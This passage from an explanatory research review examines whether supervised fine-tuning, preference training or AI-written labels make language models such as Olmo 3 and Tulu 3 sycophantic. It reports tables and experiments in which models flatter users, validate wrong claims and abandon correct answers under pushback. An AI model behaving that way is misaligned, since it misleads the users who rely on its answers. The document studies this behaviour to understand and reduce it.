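| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
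| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT version's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those increases were in Olmo 3. It lowered the score in four others, so the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points.

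The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the later stages, because a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50% on the opinion test. If we count only the points above 50, Tulu 3 after SFT was at 83% of the level it reached after preference training. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for Olmo 3 on the same test, and it came from the final reinforcement learning stage, which follows preference training.

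The base model scores are harder to interpret. In the pushback test, the base models' prompt ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer should change. In the opinion test, a base model may be predicting what the invented user would answer rather than giving its own view. The study is therefore better evidence about SFT than about pretraining.

Averages also hide changes in the kind of sycophancy. When Olmo 3 replied to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised the share of replies that offered emotional validation from 74% to 88%. But it lowered the share that accepted the users' framing of the conflict from 88% to 71%.

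Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it gave the answer a user wanted with its activity when it gave the other answer, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Then they scored each training text by how strongly it activated that direction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT.

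This is weaker evidence than the tests. A typical example from Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a maths problem about a farmer weighing his cows, with nothing sycophantic in it. Counting examples also doesn't measure the difference between two answers, which is what DPO learns from in preference training. In all three families, the chosen answers activated the direction slightly more than the rejected ones.

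### An increase without sycophantic examples

Three months earlier, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* had reported a large increase at this stage. The researchers asked Olmo 3 multiple-choice questions and challenged its correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The SFT version switched to a wrong answer about 12% of the time and the DPO version 32%. The final reinforcement learning stage hardly changed the rate.

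Nothing in the preference data obviously taught this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The researchers found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer under pressure in any of them. A language model also graded all the pairs for agreement with the user and found it in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

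So the labels favoured correcting the user, but the model still became more likely to abandon a correct answer. This doesn't refute the covariance account, which depends on the rewards for the prompts where sycophancy occurs, because a model trained on one kind of prompt can learn a reward that favours agreement on another. Developers therefore can't rule out such a reward by checking that the chosen answers look honest.

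### How the gap between two writers carries over

For half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Call them C and R, and let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that they write answer y. If someone shows you two answers, one from each model, the odds that y₁ is C's are

[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] / [p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)].

The logarithm of these odds is a difference between two numbers, one for each answer, just as in the Bradley-Terry model. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)). Putting it into the standard solution gives

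π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^β.

Training makes an answer more common in the student if C is more likely than R to write it, even if C seldom does. In the tests, Qwen3 32B (C) gave in to pushback 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B (R) only 0.6%. A student that only imitated C would end up near 13.6%. But C's odds of giving in are about 26 times R's. If training at β = 1 multiplied the student's odds by that full ratio, a student that started at 12.5% would end up at 79%.

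Some of it carried over, even though the pairs contain almost no pushback. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 38%, while training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged raised it to 21%. SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset also raised it to 21%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that learn by contrasting good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

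To test the explanation, the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

The larger writer was often the more sycophantic one, so size could have produced part of this pattern. OLMo 2's models help separate size from sycophancy because the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, gave way 46% of the time, against 27% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The student gave way 12% of the time when the larger model's answers were the chosen ones, about the same as before training, and 18% when the smaller model's were.

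One test reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. The student then gave way 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels (38% in the study's detailed results). The direction of the contrast therefore matters, but the reversal didn't produce a model that reliably keeps to correct answers. Compared with training on the original labels, accuracy on the full multiple-choice test fell from 58% to 39%, and the student gave way 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option. Qwen3 0.6B behaves in a similar way, so the student may have learned to repeat its answer unless someone offers another.

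Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to the behaviour didn't reduce it either. Adding 10,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs raised the rate only to 14%, and it took 75,000 to reach 31%. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the data, perhaps in small habits of wording that distinguish one writer from the other.

### Why two studies of Olmo 3 disagree

Both studies tested the same Olmo 3 versions but challenged their answers differently. Yang and colleagues always suggested a specific wrong answer, sometimes supported by a claim of expertise or an invented citation. The 12% and 32% figures come from challenges that suggested no alternative answer. The table compares the results.

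| Share of correct answers abandoned | Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Tulu 3, SFT | Tulu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Multiple choice, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Maths, wrong answer named | 46.9% | 53.5% | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| Medical, wrong answer named | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% |

When the user names a wrong option, Olmo 3 gives in almost every time even before preference training, so the rate has little room to rise. Olmo 3's rate did rise in the two tests where it started lowest. Both studies found that Tulu 3's rate fell in every test. The studies therefore disagree mainly about which test should represent sycophancy, and less about what happened to these models.

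Differences in how the two studies scored answers widened the gap. In the multiple-choice study, the model had to reply with a single letter, and every version faced the same 1,000 questions, all of which 49 models could answer correctly. Yang's team let models explain their answers, used another model to grade the explanations, and counted only the questions each version had got right. Half of the team's pushback also came before the model had answered, as a note giving the supposed answer.

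They then expressed the SFT version's sycophancy as a percentage of the DPO version's. For Olmo 3, this was 95% in their own pushback test but only 40% in the test with no alternative named. Many users ask "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, so the rise from 12% to 32% in that test matters in practice, but it can't represent sycophancy in general.

### Other models wrote and judged the answers

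Neither result is strong evidence about human preferences, because people didn't compare the answers in these datasets. No one judged the Qwen pairs in Olmo 3's data. The rest of that data consists mostly of answers from a pool of 23 open models, and GPT-4.1 chose the better ones. Tulu 3's developers also used a GPT model as the judge. SmolLM3's developers reused Tulu 3's preference data, partly with new answers. The dataset's name suggests that these came from the same two Qwen models. The three models are therefore less independent than they look, and the experiments test preference training with AI labels.

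In one small check against human votes, Yang and colleagues used their sycophancy direction to score 1,000 pairs of replies written by Reddit users. The preferred reply scored higher in 52% to 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, this result relies on the same doubtful measure as their analysis of the training data.

Human preferences may also have affected these models before their own preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from stronger models that had already been through preference training. On general advice questions, the Olmo 3 base model validated the user in 47% of its coherent replies. This rose to 84% after SFT, compared with 19% for replies written by people. The model could have learned to validate users from other assistants' answers in the SFT data, and those assistants may have learned it from human ratings.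 The rise during SFT therefore doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided these problems by examining people's choices directly. They distinguish warranted agreement, such as confirming a correct claim or acknowledging a real experience, from agreement when the user needed correction, qualification or pushback. In one of their examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. They count a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" as unwarranted agreement, even though it never says the user is right.

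The grading model placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

The table's second column shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable. The next two columns count pairs in which only one answer contained unwarranted agreement.

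| Human labels | Net preference for agreeable answers | Only preferred answer agrees wrongly | Only other answer agrees wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Arena | +8.6 points | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Much of the preference for agreement was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. The clearest exception was in Arena, where the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral claims.

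Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall signal weak, but training can amplify a weak signal, so it isn't necessarily harmless. In HH-RLHF, answers with unwarranted agreement beat answers without it by 8.8% to 6.4%, or odds of 1.375 to 1. If every relevant pair had those odds, ideal training at β = 10 would multiply a model's odds of unwarranted agreement by 1.375¹⁰, or about 24. A model that showed unwarranted agreement 10% of the time would end up showing it 73% of the time. The same calculation gives 49% for Arena and 11% for Community Alignment. Real training seldom gets that far, and graders agreed only moderately on which answers to flag.

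Justified votes can also make a reward model favour sycophancy. In 6.3% of Arena pairs, only the rejected answer wrongly disputed a valid claim, compared with 2.2% in which only the preferred answer did. People were right to penalise this, but a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from false ones could learn from such votes that agreement is good in general. More careful annotators wouldn't solve this, because these votes are already correct. Developers would need more examples in which the user is wrong, or a reward model with more factual knowledge.

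This study didn't involve training a model on the labels, so it measures the pressure toward sycophancy in human data but not the effect of that pressure. Sharma's team saw some forms of sycophancy increase when they trained against Claude 2's reward model, which had learned partly from human preferences. That is more direct evidence that human feedback can contribute to sycophancy than anything in the three newer studies.

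### Would written principles and AI judges help?

Developers could replace human labels with written principles and a model that applies them, as in Constitutional AI. Principles are easier to inspect and correct than the tastes of thousands of annotators, but they can also introduce sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one set of marking instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. None of the prompts mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on each set.

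After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasise the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at about six points, and was still growing when training stopped.

The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause the problem. Among 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased unwarranted agreement, while emphasising others, such as realistic expectations, reduced it. Developers can find harmful written principles by checking which answers the judge rewards when a user is plainly wrong.

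AI labels may also be better than human ones at favouring corrections. In Olmo 3's data, the answer that endorsed a false premise won about one time in ten. In HH-RLHF, when only one answer in a pair showed unwarranted agreement, that answer won 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the studies used different graders and definitions, and a tiny model wrote many of Olmo 3's rejected answers. Olmo 3 still became more likely to give in to users, so a judge that favours the right answers isn't enough if the writers of the answers differ in other habits.

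The transfer study suggests generating training answers with models that have similar rates of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge choose from a large pool of models. Tulu 3's developers did roughly this, and the model became less sycophantic under pushback. When the researchers replaced the answers in its training data with ones from the two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled during DPO.

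However, training could become less useful if the models that write the chosen and rejected answers are too closely matched. *Olmo 3* reports that a strong contrast between the two answers was critical, and that a first attempt to improve the data by using better models to write the answers brought no gain. The OLMo 2 pair suggests a compromise in which the stronger writer is no more sycophantic than the weaker one, but the study didn't test how much that pair improved general quality.

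Changing the labels also doesn't address pressure that arises in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that sycophancy rose by an average of 6.97 points when a profile of the user preceded the question. All 14 models became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and the user's own profile added only 3.9 points after a long technical conversation. How a model reacts to a profile presumably depends on its training, but a developer who tests models without one would miss the effect, regardless of who supplied the labels.

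These studies don't settle whether AI labels cause less sycophancy than human ones. To find out, researchers could have people and a model label the same pairs of answers, train a copy of the same SFT model on each set of labels, and test both copies on claims that deserve agreement and claims that don't. Using the same answers would keep the habits of whoever wrote them from distorting the comparison.
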